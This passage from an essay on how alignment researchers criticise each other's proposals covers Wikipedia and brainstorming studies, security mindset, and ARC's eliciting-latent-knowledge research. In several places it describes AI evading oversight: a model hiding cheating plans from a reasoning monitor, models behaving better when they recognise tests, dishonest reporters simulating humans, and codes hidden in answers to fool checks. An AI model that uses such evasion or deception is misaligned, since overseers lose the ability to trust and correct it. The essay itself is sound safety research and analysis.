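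This is the strongest evidence in any of these studies that rejection can do more good than harm, but part of the improvement came from caution, because words last longer when nobody objects to them. Reverted editors changed 75 to 100 fewer words per edit than the others and became less willing to delete long-standing text. Small, careful edits can serve an encyclopedia very well, but AI safety still needs a reliable way to control very capable AI systems, and it may lose more than Wikipedia does when people learn to propose only what nobody will object to.

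The 2011 study also left it unclear how many of the people who quit were good contributors. Wikipedia's active editors had peaked at 56,400 in March 2007 and then started to decline, so Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues (2012) tried to find out in *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System*. With help from Wikipedia volunteers, they read the first edits of 100 newcomers from each half-year between 2001 and 2011, without seeing when the edits were made. They sorted the newcomers into vandals, jokers, people who meant well but didn't help, and people who made valuable contributions, and treated the last two groups as desirable.

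Among desirable newcomers, the share who had an edit reverted in their first session rose from 6.1% in early 2006 to 18.2% in early 2007. Over the same year, the share still editing two months later fell from 25.6% to 11.7% and did not recover. Desirable newcomers whose edits were reverted had about 40% lower odds of staying than those whose edits were not.

The extra reverts can explain only a small part of the collapse. Reverts hit about 12 more newcomers in every hundred. About a quarter of those 12 would normally have stayed, so even if all of them had left, the share who stayed would have dropped by three percentage points, but it dropped by fourteen. Halfaker and colleagues say only that rejection was part of the cause, and they also found that newcomers became less likely to stay over the years even when nobody reverted them. Deleted articles, which the revert figures leave out, also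 drove people away.

The way editors rejected edits also seems to have mattered. By 2010, experienced editors were using semi-automatic tools for about 40% of the reverts of desirable newcomers. These tools put suspect edits in a queue and let the user reject one with a click. Wikipedia's custom is that a reverted editor should open a discussion. When newcomers did this, editors who had reverted them by hand replied more than half the time, but users of a tool called Huggle replied 7% of the time. Newcomers reverted with a tool were even less likely to stay than those reverted by hand, though the estimate of the difference is very uncertain. Newcomers who got a message from another editor were more likely to stay, perhaps partly because people who stay longer have more time to receive one.

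The researchers had the impression that most of the rejected newcomers had simply misunderstood one of Wikipedia's norms. Editors could have made their clumsy contributions usable, but the researchers suspect that editors did this less often because the tools only let them accept or reject contributions. Sabien similarly asked LessWrong's critics to help finish half-baked ideas.

Some Wikipedia research is more encouraging about criticism itself. Halfaker, Kittur and Riedl cite work by Choi and colleagues on groups of editors who collaborate on a topic. Newcomers to these groups contributed relatively more after constructive negative feedback, but not after positive feedback. *Defense Mechanism or Socialization Tactic?* (Geiger, Halfaker and colleagues, 2012) reports experiments with the notices that Wikipedia sends to people whose contributions it has rejected. It found that different approaches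 worked best for different newcomers, depending on why they had joined.

### Groups told to criticise

People who run brainstorming sessions have long told participants not to criticise, so that nobody holds back a good idea for fear of looking silly. Nemeth, Personnaz and colleagues tested the opposite advice in *The Liberating Role of Conflict in Group Creativity* (2004). They gave groups of five students, mostly women, twenty minutes to think of ways to reduce traffic congestion. The 52 groups in Berkeley worked on the San Francisco Bay Area, and the 39 in Nanterre worked on Paris. One person in each group took notes while the other four talked.

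The researchers asked every group for as many good solutions as it could find, and gave some groups no further instructions. They told the other groups that the best way to find good solutions is to come up with many, and that they should say whatever came to mind. They told some of these groups that they "should NOT criticize anyone else's ideas", and the rest that they should "debate and even criticize each other's ideas". Afterwards, each person wrote down any ideas they had kept to themselves and any new ones.

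| Instructions | Ideas per group, US | Ideas per group, France | Ideas per person, both countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 19.8 | 15.5 | 5.8 |
| Speak freely, no criticism | 23.7 | 18.3 | 6.9 |
| Speak freely, debate and criticise | 24.8 | 21.0 | 7.4 |

The figure per person is a quarter of the group's ideas plus the ones that the person wrote down afterwards.

The groups in the bottom row came up with the most ideas in both countries, the opposite of what we would expect if criticism made people hold back. They clearly beat the groups who heard only the task, but they had also been advised to say whatever came to mind, which the task-only groups had not. The fairer comparison is with the groups told not to criticise, and the advantage over them during the discussion was small enough to be chance. It reached statistical significance only in the per-person total, 7.4 against 6.9.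 Even that result is weaker than it looks, because the test treated the four speakers in a group as independent when they all shared the same group score.

In the experiment by Nemeth and colleagues, permission to criticise did no visible harm, which is a problem for the usual brainstorming rule against criticism. But they counted ideas without rating their quality, and they reported the instructions they gave but not how much criticism followed. Students who were told to criticise may have been polite to each other anyway, and they had little at stake if someone criticised their proposal for a bus lane.

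Jared Curhan at MIT was surprised by findings like these and set out to learn when they hold. In *Cooperative Criticism*, Curhan, Labuzova and Mehta (2021) recruited people at community meetings about MIT's plans to build in Kendall Square, near its campus. Walsh describes the experiment in *Should we allow criticism while brainstorming?*, an article from MIT's business school. The researchers told about half of the groups to be careful not to criticise and told the rest to feel free to. They also asked some groups only to list ideas and others to list ideas and then pick the most promising one, which they expected to make people compete.

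Among groups that only listed ideas, those free to criticise produced 16% more ideas, and outside observers rated the ideas 17% more creative. Among groups that also had to pick a favourite, those free to criticise produced 16% fewer ideas, and the observers rated the ideas 23% less creative.

The researchers ran a laboratory study to check whether people in the competitive groups had simply criticised each other more nastily. Everyone received the same criticism while working on a dispute between a union and a company. Criticism again helped when two union members were working together and hurt when one person represented the union and the other the management. The researchers think people can take criticism as help when they are cooperating but take it as an attack when they are competing.

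### How the settings compare with an alignment forum

These results conflict less than they appear to, because the researchers were studying quite different experiences and calling most of them negative feedback.

| Setting | Did people agree to criticism? | What they got | Who from |
|---|---|---|---|
| News sites | Only by commenting | Votes without reasons | Strangers |
| Wikipedia | Only by editing | Removal of their work, sometimes with an explanation | Strangers, often more experienced |
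| Student groups | Yes, everyone heard the same rule | Spoken objections | Teammates for twenty minutes |
| Kendall Square groups | Yes, everyone heard the same rule | Spoken objections | Teammates or rivals |
| LessWrong and the EA Forum | Only by posting, unless they ask for more | Votes, written objections and sometimes contempt | Strangers, colleagues and possible employers |

Of these, Wikipedia is the most like an alignment forum, at least for someone writing their first post. A newcomer offers some work in public, and people with more standing judge it by rules that the newcomer may not know. The likeness is closest when moderators reject a post, and weaker when a reader writes a critical comment, since the post stays up and the author can answer. The news sites have little in common with a forum except the voting system. The brainstorming groups are more like a research team's weekly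 meeting, where people share half-formed ideas with colleagues they will see again tomorrow. Results from those groups are a good reason for a research team to argue more, but we can't learn much from them about comment threads.

Nemeth and colleagues said they were defending conflict over ideas, not personalities. They cite a study by Jehn and Mannix in which members of the best-performing teams trusted each other, had little personal conflict and felt free to disagree openly. They also report that people who play devil's advocate stimulate less creative thought than people who really disagree. None of these experiments compared the effects of giving the same criticism politely to some people and contemptuously to others, which is the comparison most needed for an argument about tone.

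Some evidence suggests that a judgement of someone's work also affects how people judge the person. On CNN, after someone's comment was rated badly, other readers marked down that person's later comments in the same discussion by 48 percentage points more than the wording would have predicted. Cheng and colleagues warn that their model may overestimate this effect. If something similar happens on LessWrong, readers may judge an author's second post more harshly because the first was poorly received, even if every critic stuck to the argument.

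Agreeing to criticism in advance probably makes it easier to take. In the student groups, everyone knew that the experimenter had asked for objections, so an objection wasn't rude, and anyone who received one could object in return a minute later. An author who asks readers to criticise a draft is in a similar position, unlike one who finds a stranger's list of faults under a finished post. These experiments never compared invited and uninvited criticism, so this is a guess, though a fairly safe one.

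The Kendall Square result is harder to apply, because people on an alignment forum both cooperate and compete. They all want AI to go well, but they also want the same grants and jobs, and many think their own approach should get the money. Just having to choose a favourite idea made the groups at MIT competitive, and choosing between research agendas is a large part of what alignment researchers use their forums for. Outsiders' criticism is likely to be received worst, because people find criticism of their group less constructive and less legitimate when it comes from a non-member. A sound objection from an unknown account may therefore do less good than the same objection from a colleague.

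The studies support some of the complaint about critics. A negative reviewer can look clever, readers are swayed by scores they can't check, and newcomers who get rejected often leave. But the studies don't support the idea that criticism generally reduces output. Downvoted commenters wrote more, Wikipedia ended up with more lasting text, and groups allowed to criticise had at least as many ideas, except when their members were competing. Newcomers rejected by someone senior without much explanation seem to be most at risk, and a forum could protect them without asking anyone to go easier on established researchers such as Paul Christiano.

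LessWrong could test this fairly easily, because its moderators already reject posts from new users. They could send a random half of those users the usual notice and the other half a few sentences about what was wrong and how to fix it, then count how many in each group submit a better post.

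## The argument that an adversarial problem needs harsh criticism

Most experiments on criticism used work that could do little harm. A poor idea for easing traffic in Paris does no harm until somebody carries it out, and Wikipedia's editors can undo a bad edit in seconds. People who defend harsh criticism think safety schemes for powerful AI are different because they address an adversarial problem, in which something capable searches for flaws in the solution.

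They argue that a capable enough AI system may find any flaw in a scheme meant to control it, however obscure, and that some of the resulting failures would leave nobody able to try again. Designers are bad at finding flaws in their own schemes. An unsound scheme that looks sound may also be worse than no scheme, because a company might deploy a system it would otherwise have held back. They conclude that other people should criticize proposals harshly and early.

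### Why rare flaws matter

The reasoning comes from computer security. Yudkowsky set it out in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It is a fictional dialogue in which Coral, a security professional, explains the subject to Amber, a philanthropist. Coral imagines a program that receives a kilobyte of data at a time, which allows about 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs, and supposes that 10¹⁰⁰ of them make it misbehave. These are such a tiny share of the total that a computer trying a billion random inputs a second would not hit one before the end of the universe, but an attacker who understands the program might be able to work one out.

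The same thing could happen to the invented monitor that caught three-quarters of the deceptive transcripts it had not seen before. If the larger model whose reasoning it reads learns which wordings the monitor misses and uses only those, the monitor could catch almost nothing.

The larger model doesn't have to be malicious for this to happen. Coral tells Amber that the enemy matters less than optimisation, meaning any process that systematically selects for particular outcomes. Training is such a process. If developers penalise the larger model whenever the monitor flags its writing, they encourage both honest plans and dishonest plans that the monitor can't recognise. Yudkowsky makes this point about any detector of bad intentions in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect disaster first published in 2022. OpenAI's researchers saw the effect in 2025, when they penalised a model during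 training for writing down plans to cheat on coding tasks. The model learned to leave the plans out of its reasoning and went on cheating.

Coral also distinguishes two skills, and the difference affects how an author should respond to criticism. The easier skill is imagining attacks and blocking them. A programmer worried about theft of a password file might encrypt it and hide the key elsewhere on the machine. The machine can still decrypt the passwords, so an attacker can try to make it do so. Hiding seven keys in seven places hardly helps, because anyone who has found the first two can probably read the whole disk.

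It is harder to learn to stop assuming that nobody can read the file. The machine can store a one-way hash of each password, which is a scrambled version that it can compare with what a user types. The hash can't be turned back into the password, so a thief who steals the hashes can't log in with them.

An author who fixes each flaw critics find may therefore get no closer to a sound design. In *Why the Worst Cryptography is in the Systems that Pass Initial Analysis*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier describes an untrained client who insisted on inventing his own encryption algorithm. Schneier's company broke it in a day, and after the client fixed it, they broke it again in two days. Because one weak part can ruin an otherwise excellent system, Schneier advises designers to use as few parts as possible and to reuse ones that people already have reason to trust.

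### Why authors miss their own flaws

Schneier writes in *Schneier's Law* that anyone "can create an algorithm that he himself can't break". People go wrong when they treat their own failure to break it as evidence that nobody else can. He thinks this mistake comes partly from a habit of mind. In *The Security Mindset*, Schneier (2008) writes that engineers think about how to make things work, while security people think about how to make them fail. For example, when a friend was surprised that the makers of a toy ant farm would post live ants to its owner, Schneier was more interested that they would post them to anyone whose address you gave them.

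Several readers objected that good engineers think about failure all the time. Another replied that engineers mostly plan for accidents, such as lightning striking a power line, and rarely for someone causing a failure on purpose. Emmett Shear, a programmer who had founded a company and handled its security, wrote that he could do both kinds of thinking but never on the same day.

MIRI's dialogue describes a more extreme case, the kind of amateur who invents a cipher that combines the message with a repeated password. An expert can break this cipher with almost no effort. When someone asks the amateur what could go wrong, he says that a user who loses the password will lose the data forever because his encryption is too strong.

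This is a good argument for having other people attack a scheme, but it doesn't settle whether they should be harsh about it. Yudkowsky takes up that question in a second dialogue from 2017, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*. Amber has invested in a company building drones to buy and sell goods in poor countries, and asks Coral to give its founder some security tips. Amber wants Coral to be gentle, make clear that the problems aren't too serious, avoid examples that sound far-fetched and start with the cheapest fixes. Coral believes that the wrong person is running the company and that nothing can fix this, which is impossible to explain within those limits.

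Critics shouldn't understate a serious problem to spare someone's feelings. But Coral could tell the founder the whole truth without mocking him, so the story supports bluntness but not contempt.

The same dialogue gives a reason to criticize a project early. The founder plans to think about security once he has a working prototype. Coral replies that nobody can add it afterwards, because every part exposed to an attacker has to be robust, and so does every part connected to those. Coral guesses that a careful version of a novel project takes at least 50% longer or two years longer than a careless one, whichever is less. Hearing a fatal objection before starting that work could save years of effort.

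### When there is no second attempt

People usually solve technical problems by failing and trying again. *AGI Ruin* argues that this will stop working once an AI system can kill everyone. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.) Developers can learn a lot from weaker systems, but their methods have to work the first time they run one this dangerous.

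Yudkowsky expects some problems to appear only once AI systems are dangerously capable. For example, a system can't seriously consider overthrowing its developers until it might succeed, so its earlier good behaviour is weak evidence of what it will do later. Other problems may stay hidden once a system learns to look better behaved than it is. He reasons that if systems learn this about midway through the order in which problems emerge, around half of the problems will first emerge in systems that can already conceal them.

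He would accept an AI that performed some enormous useful task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, but he thinks current methods are far from meeting even that standard. He also complains that people trying to build AGI put less work into looking for flaws than engineers put into double-checking an ordinary bridge.

Even if authors are bad at finding flaws in their own plans, Yudkowsky wants the leaders of these projects to look for them instead of leaving that to others. This fits his second dialogue, in which Coral says that a company doing something new and dangerous needs a skilled breaker among its founders, because an outside adviser would have to win an argument every time.

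### Soares on eliciting latent knowledge

Nate Soares, also of MIRI, scrutinised his colleagues' research in this way in a 2022 post on how various plans miss the hard parts of alignment. His main worry is what he calls the sharp left turn, when an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas but its good behaviour does not. He compares this to human evolution, in which natural selection shaped people to have descendants, but they invented birth control once they were clever enough.

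One plan he criticises is eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), a line of research at Christiano's organisation, the Alignment Research Center. Developers would train a second system, the reporter, alongside the main AI. It would read the AI's internal workings and tell people what the AI knows. If the AI began to consider deceiving its developers, they would find out and could train the tendency away while it was still weak.

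Soares asks what would happen to this arrangement at the sharp left turn. The AI might gain its new abilities by some route other than training, much as people acquired most of their technology through culture rather than genes. The developers correct the AI through training, so their corrections might reach the new abilities too late or not at all.

The AI might also begin to think in concepts that are new to the reporter. Soares imagines a scientist who scans animals' brains throughout evolution and gets quite good at reading the visual cortex. Then the animals start doing topology, and the scanner is suddenly of little use.

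If the reporter kept up with the original AI, it would have to understand a very capable and alien mind. It would then probably be very capable itself, and might go through its own sharp left turn. The developers would need a way to keep the reporter honest, which is as hard as keeping the original AI honest.

Soares raises a related objection to a proposal to train AI systems to be truthful. He says that nobody knows how to keep a highly capable AI pursuing a chosen goal, even one as simple as making as much diamond as possible, and that truth is much harder to define than diamond.

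The criticism of ELK is strong if the sharp left turn happens roughly as Soares describes. He doesn't establish in the post that it will, and admits he is giving his view of the various plans without full arguments.

By his rough count, nine or more of the approaches he discussed either assumed the hard problem away or tried to avoid it. About three, all with MIRI's support, worked on part of it, and one or two others might help if they succeeded far beyond his expectations. He had written most of the researchers' lines himself, warned that he had probably misunderstood some of them, and had shown drafts to only a few of the people concerned.

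Soares criticized the plans unusually harshly but called all the people behind them highly commendable. Despite his very low opinion of the existing proposals, he wanted more of them. He would start to feel hopeful if two hundred people were pursuing a hundred different plans, each of which would solve the problem if it worked, even without believing in any one of them.

### Christiano's objections

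Christiano concedes a lot in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, the best-known reply to Yudkowsky. He agrees that powerful AI could permanently take control from people, and that many alignment projects make no progress on the main difficulties. He expects that companies will be able to build valuable products without solving alignment, and that alignment research will therefore have to rely on careful reasoning more than most fields do. He also thinks no current plan is likely to work without a lot of revision.

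He accepts that developers must succeed on the first critical try, but he thinks they can learn from experiments and failures before then. He thinks researchers can deliberately create alignment failures, including deception, in systems too weak to do much damage. He argues that solving deception would let them study the problems it conceals, and that if they never solve it, those problems hardly matter because they will already have lost. Yudkowsky also thinks developers should try to trigger problems early, but he doubts that they will foresee all of them or that their remedies will still work on a far more capable system.

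Experience with newer models supports some of what Christiano and Yudkowsky each say. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported on an attempt to train models not to break rules covertly. The rate of covert actions in one model, o3, fell from 13% to 0.4%. Christiano had predicted roughly this kind of progress, in which researchers find a dangerous tendency in a model that isn't yet very dangerous, try a remedy and measure the result. But the trained models also recognised more often that they were being tested, and the researchers found that this recognition made them behave better. That fits Yudkowsky's warning that behaviour is a poor guide to a system that may be deceptive.

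The models of 2026 are far more capable than those of 2022, and developers have so far been able to correct failures and try again. Models also help people find mistakes in research, which Christiano expected to happen well before they became catastrophically dangerous. This doesn't settle what will happen at the first critical try, because Yudkowsky also expected developers to get plenty of second attempts before then. In 2022, Soares complained about people who planned to change their minds if language models turned out to be bad at answering ethical questions, because his view never predicted that they would be.

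Christiano also objects to how Yudkowsky moves from a possible failure to a likely one. A critic who finds a flaw in the current version of a method has shown that this version fails. To show that the whole line of research is hopeless, the critic must also argue that nobody will find a version without the flaw, and Christiano thinks Yudkowsky often skips this step. For instance, MIRI tried and failed to find a formula for an AI that would let people shut it down. Christiano considers this weak evidence that no such formula exists, because MIRI would probably also fail at most of the problems that established fields routinely solve. He thinks Yudkowsky is much more open-minded about what a future AI might think of than about what future researchers might.

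Christiano adds that in almost every field, checking a piece of work is far easier than producing it, so people might be able to judge a safety scheme designed by a system cleverer than they are. *AGI Ruin* gives the counterexample of an air conditioner. People in the thirteenth century could have studied every part of the plans for one and still not understood why cold air would come out. Checking may be easy when people know the relevant science and nearly impossible when they don't. If so, neither rule of thumb is much help in assessing a particular scheme.

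Critics are also fallible, for much the same reason as authors. Someone who can't think of an answer to their own criticism hasn't shown that no answer exists. In security, critics can prove their point by breaking the system. Schneier tells readers to ask anyone who claims to have a secure design what they have broken. Someone who criticises a plan for controlling a future superhuman AI has no system to break yet, so other people have to decide how far to trust the critic's prediction.

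Amber asks Coral how anyone can know that they have the rarer skill and aren't overrating themselves. Coral responds by encouraging underconfident readers but offers no test. Christiano would like Yudkowsky either to make predictions others can check or to write out his arguments in enough detail for others to examine.

Christiano made a similar complaint in the comments on Soares's post. He listed four ways an AI might gain abilities outside ordinary training, such as searching for plans internally or choosing new ways to think. He saw real problems in some of them but none that was fatal to ELK, and he asked for a concrete example of a problem that was. He felt like a cryptographer trying to stop a known type of attack while a sceptic keeps telling him that the real difficulty is that security is hard.

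John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, replied that the hardest part of alignment may be turning a vague difficulty into a concrete one. If so, people who work only on problems they can already describe might never reach the hardest part. He compared Christiano's standard to refusing to form any opinion about an updated vaccine until the final clinical trial is over.

Wentworth is right that a vague worry can be correct. But an author can do very little with one, and if it is mistaken, nobody can show that it is. A vague worry seems to be a good reason to spend some time looking for a concrete example, but not to drop a project.

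The last disagreement is over what happens when people accept an unsound scheme. Soares quotes his colleague Rob Bensinger, who worried that calling today's image classifiers "aligned" would give people a false sense of progress on a much harder problem. An unsound scheme does harm if a company relaxes because of it. However, Yudkowsky and Christiano both expect companies to press ahead with or without a sound scheme, and rejecting a flawed one prevents a disaster only if the rejection changes what somebody does. A company that was going to deploy its model anyway is probably better off with a monitor that catches three-quarters of deceptions than with no monitor, as long as it keeps its other precautions.

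### Testing a proposal and relying on it

An example with made-up numbers shows how much it matters what a proposal is used for. Suppose researchers make 100 proposals, of which 5 are sound. A strict reviewer passes 60% of the sound proposals and 5% of the unsound ones. A lenient reviewer passes 95% of the sound proposals and 40% of the unsound ones.

In one version, people test every proposal that passes. Each test lowers the total value by 1 and reliably shows whether the proposal is sound, and each sound proposal adds 100. In the other, people skip the tests and adopt whatever passes, and each unsound proposal subtracts 100.

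| Reviewer | Sound proposals passed | Unsound proposals passed | Net value if tested | Net value if adopted untested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 3 | 4.75 | 292 | −175 |
| Lenient | 4.75 | 38 | 432 | −3,325 |

With testing, the lenient reviewer wastes 38 tests on unsound proposals, but the extra sound ones easily make up for this. The gain outweighs the waste until each test uses resources worth more than 5, or a twentieth of the value of a sound proposal. Without testing, the lenient reviewer causes a catastrophe, and even the strict one does more harm than good, so it would be better to reject everything. To do more good than harm, the strict reviewer would have to pass no more than about 3% of the unsound proposals.

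Reviewers should therefore be harsher when deciding whether to rely on something than when deciding whether to test it. A researcher needs only a reasonable chance of learning something to justify spending a month testing a monitor on a small model, but a company needs far better evidence before relying on that monitor to control a dangerous system. Coral makes a similar exception in *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, saying that if software can't destroy anything important when it fails, fixing bugs as they turn up is probably the better use of limited resources.

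The example assumes that the number of proposals stays at 100 however harsh the reviewer is. If harsh reviews discourage people from making proposals, the strict reviewer does worse in the testing version than the table shows.

Yudkowsky would probably object more to the assumption that tests are reliable. Suppose tests miss some unsound proposals and a company adopts them, again at a loss of 100 each. The lenient reviewer sends eight times as many unsound proposals to be tested, so the strict reviewer does better if the tests miss more than about 4% of them. If a company will treat a passed test as permission to deploy, then someone who expects the worst flaws to stay hidden until a system is dangerous has good reason to want strict review even before testing. If a pass leads only to a harder test, the case for leniency at the start is much stronger.

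## Builder and breaker: criticism as a step in making a proposal

When Christiano asked Soares for a concrete problem with ELK, he was asking for the kind of criticism his own team had already written. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) propose nine ways to solve ELK and describe how each could fail. They present this as a game between a builder, who proposes a way to train an AI system, and a breaker, who looks for a case where it goes wrong.

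### The diamond and the camera

The report's example is a vault that protects a diamond. The vault has a camera and more locks and traps than the owner can operate, so the owner trains an AI system, the predictor, to predict what the camera will show after any sequence of actions. People judge which predicted videos look good, and the system searches for actions that lead to such videos.

This search can't distinguish a safe diamond from one that only looks safe. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a screen showing a picture of it in front of the camera, the video looks the same as if the diamond were still there. But the predictor probably couldn't have predicted that video unless something in its internal calculations, called its latent knowledge, reflected the screen. With access to those calculations, the reporter could tell the owner whether the diamond is still in the room, but training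 the reporter to answer truthfully is the hard part.

More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and his co-authors didn't want to rely on them, because the owner would have to keep adding sensors to guard against their own security system.

### Five moves and five replies

The builder starts with the obvious method, which is to train the reporter on cases easy enough for people to label. A weak AI runs the vault, so any tampering is clumsy enough for people to notice. The builder trains the reporter on their answers and hopes it will stay truthful in harder cases, where people can't tell what happened.

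The breaker has to describe a situation in which this fails. Suppose the predictor and the owner both reason with Bayes nets, networks of variables linked by probabilities. The predictor's variables represent what is at each point in space. The owner's variables represent whether the diamond is in the room, in a thief's bag or abroad. The builder hopes for what the report calls a direct translator, a reporter that finds the diamond among the predictor's variables and translates its position into the owner's terms. The breaker describes what the report calls a human simulator, a reporter that uses only the predicted video and answers with what a person watching it would believe.

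The translator and the simulator give the same answers in easy cases, so the training data can't favour the translator. If the people labelling the data make mistakes, the data favour the simulator, which copies those mistakes. But when a skilled thief swaps the diamond for a fake, the translator reports the theft, while the simulator reports that all is well. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* gives the example of asking a simulator for a superintelligent insight and being told that the people you dislike cause all the world's problems.

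To repair the method, the builder needs cases that fool an observer but that somebody understands. A person could run the vault, try to trick other people, and then label what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator thinks of three and uses one of them. An observer thinks of three others, finds no sign of them, and concludes that nobody has tampered with the camera. A reporter that imitates this observer gets the training example wrong.

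The breaker replies with a reporter that imitates a more patient observer, who checks for all hundred weaknesses. This reporter passes the training examples but fails when the AI uses an attack no person could have thought of, perhaps one that relies on an undiscovered fact about how transistors can corrupt a computer's memory.

The builder then gives people AI assistants to teach them what the predictor knows, and the breaker grants that the assistants are honest. Even so, training a network to predict something may take far less computation than producing an explanation that people can follow. For example, predicting how proteins fold might take much less computation than explaining why a particular protein folds as it does. ARC (the Alignment Research Center) wants a method that needs little more computation than ordinary training, and within that limit people may never learn everything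 the predictor knows. The reporter can then imitate the best-informed person that the limit allows.

So the builder proposes to skip the explanations, search directly for the model of the world that would help people predict best, and have them adopt it. The breaker points out that this model might contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond. People who used it would predict the video very well but still couldn't tell whether the diamond was there.

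It seems that some reporter can pass by imitating the people who wrote the labels, however good the labels are. Christiano and colleagues concluded that better data would not be enough and began looking for ways to penalise the simulator for its internal workings. One difference is that the simulator needs the finished video, while a translator can answer as soon as the predictor has computed that the thief took the diamond. The builder therefore penalises reporters that rely on the late stages of the predictor's computation.

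The breaker responds by describing a careful thief who rigs the camera first and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the thief has rigged the camera, the owner is certain to believe that the diamond is safe, even though the thief may not have decided whether to take it. The predictor works out what the owner will believe before it works out what happens to the diamond, so a reporter under pressure to answer early can base its answer on the owner's belief.

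### What counts as a break

A break counts only if the model understands the question and gives a plainly wrong answer despite knowing the right one. The best evidence that it knows the right answer is that it correctly predicts the visible effects of an event while denying that the event happened. Borderline cases, such as a diamond that is halfway out of the door, don't count.

The failure doesn't have to be likely. Christiano and colleagues accept that real networks reason in much messier ways than a Bayes net. But a predictor could conceivably work at least partly like one, and if it does, "our training strategy is not allowed to fail". Like Yudkowsky, they worry that a method might stop working soon after AI systems overtake people, leaving too little time to find another.

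Christiano (2021), in *My research methodology*, adds a more practical reason for accepting a single story of failure. Thinking of one way an algorithm could fail is usually much quicker than finding out how it behaves, so a researcher can assess many ideas on paper in the time it would take to build one. When a commenter asked how convincing a story must be before he gives up on an algorithm, he said that he treats a story as "plausible until proven implausible".

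The builder is allowed to prove that the breaker's story of failure is implausible. Christiano's objection to searching for the best model of the world was a story in which an AI simulated everything atom by atom. This turned out to be impossible, because the simulation would have to include the computer running it. He then found a more complicated version without this fault, so the idea still failed. People rarely examine an objection this closely once it has enough upvotes in a comment thread.

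### How the game differs from a comment thread

One commenter in the earlier example of a deception monitor predicted that a dangerous model would learn to keep its plans out of its written reasoning. A breaker making the same point would have to say how the model was trained, why that training rewarded hiding the plan, and what the model would write instead. The author could then dispute one of these details or redesign the monitor to catch that kind of writing.

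In *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* (2022), Abram Demski describes the game as cooperative. Both players want a plan that avoids catastrophe, but the breaker is mainly responsible for making sure they don't accept a bad plan, and the builder for making sure they don't reject a good one. A helpful breaker looks for a case that defeats as many similar proposals as possible, so that the builder doesn't have to try them one by one. Demski takes it as a good sign when a breaker can find only fiddly technical faults, because the basic idea may be sound enough to be worth working out in detail.

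A breaker may feel that a whole plan is doomed but be able to point only to small faults. Demski thinks those faults are worth reporting anyway. If the feeling is wrong, the builder gets useful corrections, and if it is right, the breaker can rule out one version after another. This partly answers Wentworth's complaint that people who insist on concrete problems may never reach the hardest part of alignment, because the breaker can keep the vague worry about the whole plan while the builder works on the small faults.

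Demski thinks the game also explains a common misunderstanding. Alignment researchers often warn that an AI trained with rewards might seize control of the reward signal, and outsiders take this for a confident prediction. Demski considers the warning a breaker's move. If someone proposed a plan that depended on the AI seizing the signal, the breaker would ask what happens if it doesn't.

A builder and breaker who share a goal may also share blind spots. Christiano describes his research as alternating between thinking of an algorithm and a way it could fail, so he is often attacking his own ideas. Schneier's warning that anyone can design something that they themselves can't break applies to him too. In January 2022, ARC invited the public to take part.

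### The prize contest

The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered between $5,000 and $50,000 for a new training strategy. It listed nine features of the situations that had defeated earlier strategies, including tampering that no later check could uncover. An entry earned at least $5,000 if the breaker had to come up with something new to defeat it, so ARC was willing to pay for proposals it could break. This is very different from the treatment of builders that Elmore complained about.

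The Alignment Research Center (ARC) judged some entries early, awarding $70,000 to eight of them after reviewing 30 proposals from 25 people, according to its *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. By the end it had received 197 proposals. ARC's *ELK prize results* reports 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. Nobody won the top prize of $50,000.

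Most entries belonged to a few families, and ARC published a counterexample to each. These are some of the main ones:

| The builder's idea | How a dishonest reporter could still pass |
|---|---|
| Reward answers that vary with the predictor's internal state, since a simulator gives the same answer whenever the video is the same | Use the internal state like dice, to pick a random story that fits the video |
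| Penalise a reporter if another model could use its workings to predict what people will say | Scramble those workings so that no other model can use them |
| Reward answers that help a second AI with some task | Hide a code for the second AI in the answers |
| Penalise answers that change a lot when the predictor's state changes a little | Exploit a predictor that stores facts as sentences, where adding "not" is a tiny change |
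| Train a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors, starting with one simple enough for honesty to be easy | Stay honest about the old way of predicting and start simulating people when the predictor develops a new one |

About half the winning entries involved a second AI. A reporter could defeat the simplest of them by hiding information in its choice of words, and these got only an honourable mention. Better entries restricted the wording and checked that the answers were consistent with each other. ARC's counterexample to those was a reporter that hid its code in facts the camera couldn't check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. That example is easy to rule out, but ARC thought subtler ones would remain, especially where a person already suspects tampering and can't tell what is real. The better entries won prizes because ARC considered the assumption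 behind its counterexample new and more pessimistic.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) was surprised by how many good entries its contest received and by how similar they were. Most explored approaches ARC had already considered. Its researchers may have already thought of most of the possible approaches, or the entrants may have had similar ideas because they had all just read the same long report. In the second case, the contest was a weaker check on what ARC had missed than the number of entries suggests.

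### What became of the research

The report expressed hope for significant progress by the end of 2022, either towards a solution or towards understanding why the problem is hard. Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution exists and a 25% chance of major progress within a year.

The next big publication from the Alignment Research Center (ARC) was a paper on a more basic topic, the presumption of independence, which means treating two quantities as unrelated until there is some reason to connect them. ARC called the problem of making this precise central to its approach to ELK. It later described its work as an attempt to combine mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how a network computes its answers, with formal verification, which proves that a program behaves as intended.

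The change of direction makes sense after so many breaks, since nearly all of them relied on people being unable to tell from a reporter's answers which kind of reporter they have. If researchers could explain why a network gives its answers, they might be able to tell.

Christiano (2026) explained in *Returning to ARC* why he had come back to run the organisation. ARC now wants to find explanations of neural networks' behaviour automatically and use them to predict when a model's behaviour will change, for example if it tells the truth only when it believes it is in training. The plan assumes that explaining a network's behaviour isn't much harder than training the network to produce it, and Christiano gives this assumption less than even odds. He puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%. If the plan is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant probability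 that ARC will find out within six to twelve months.

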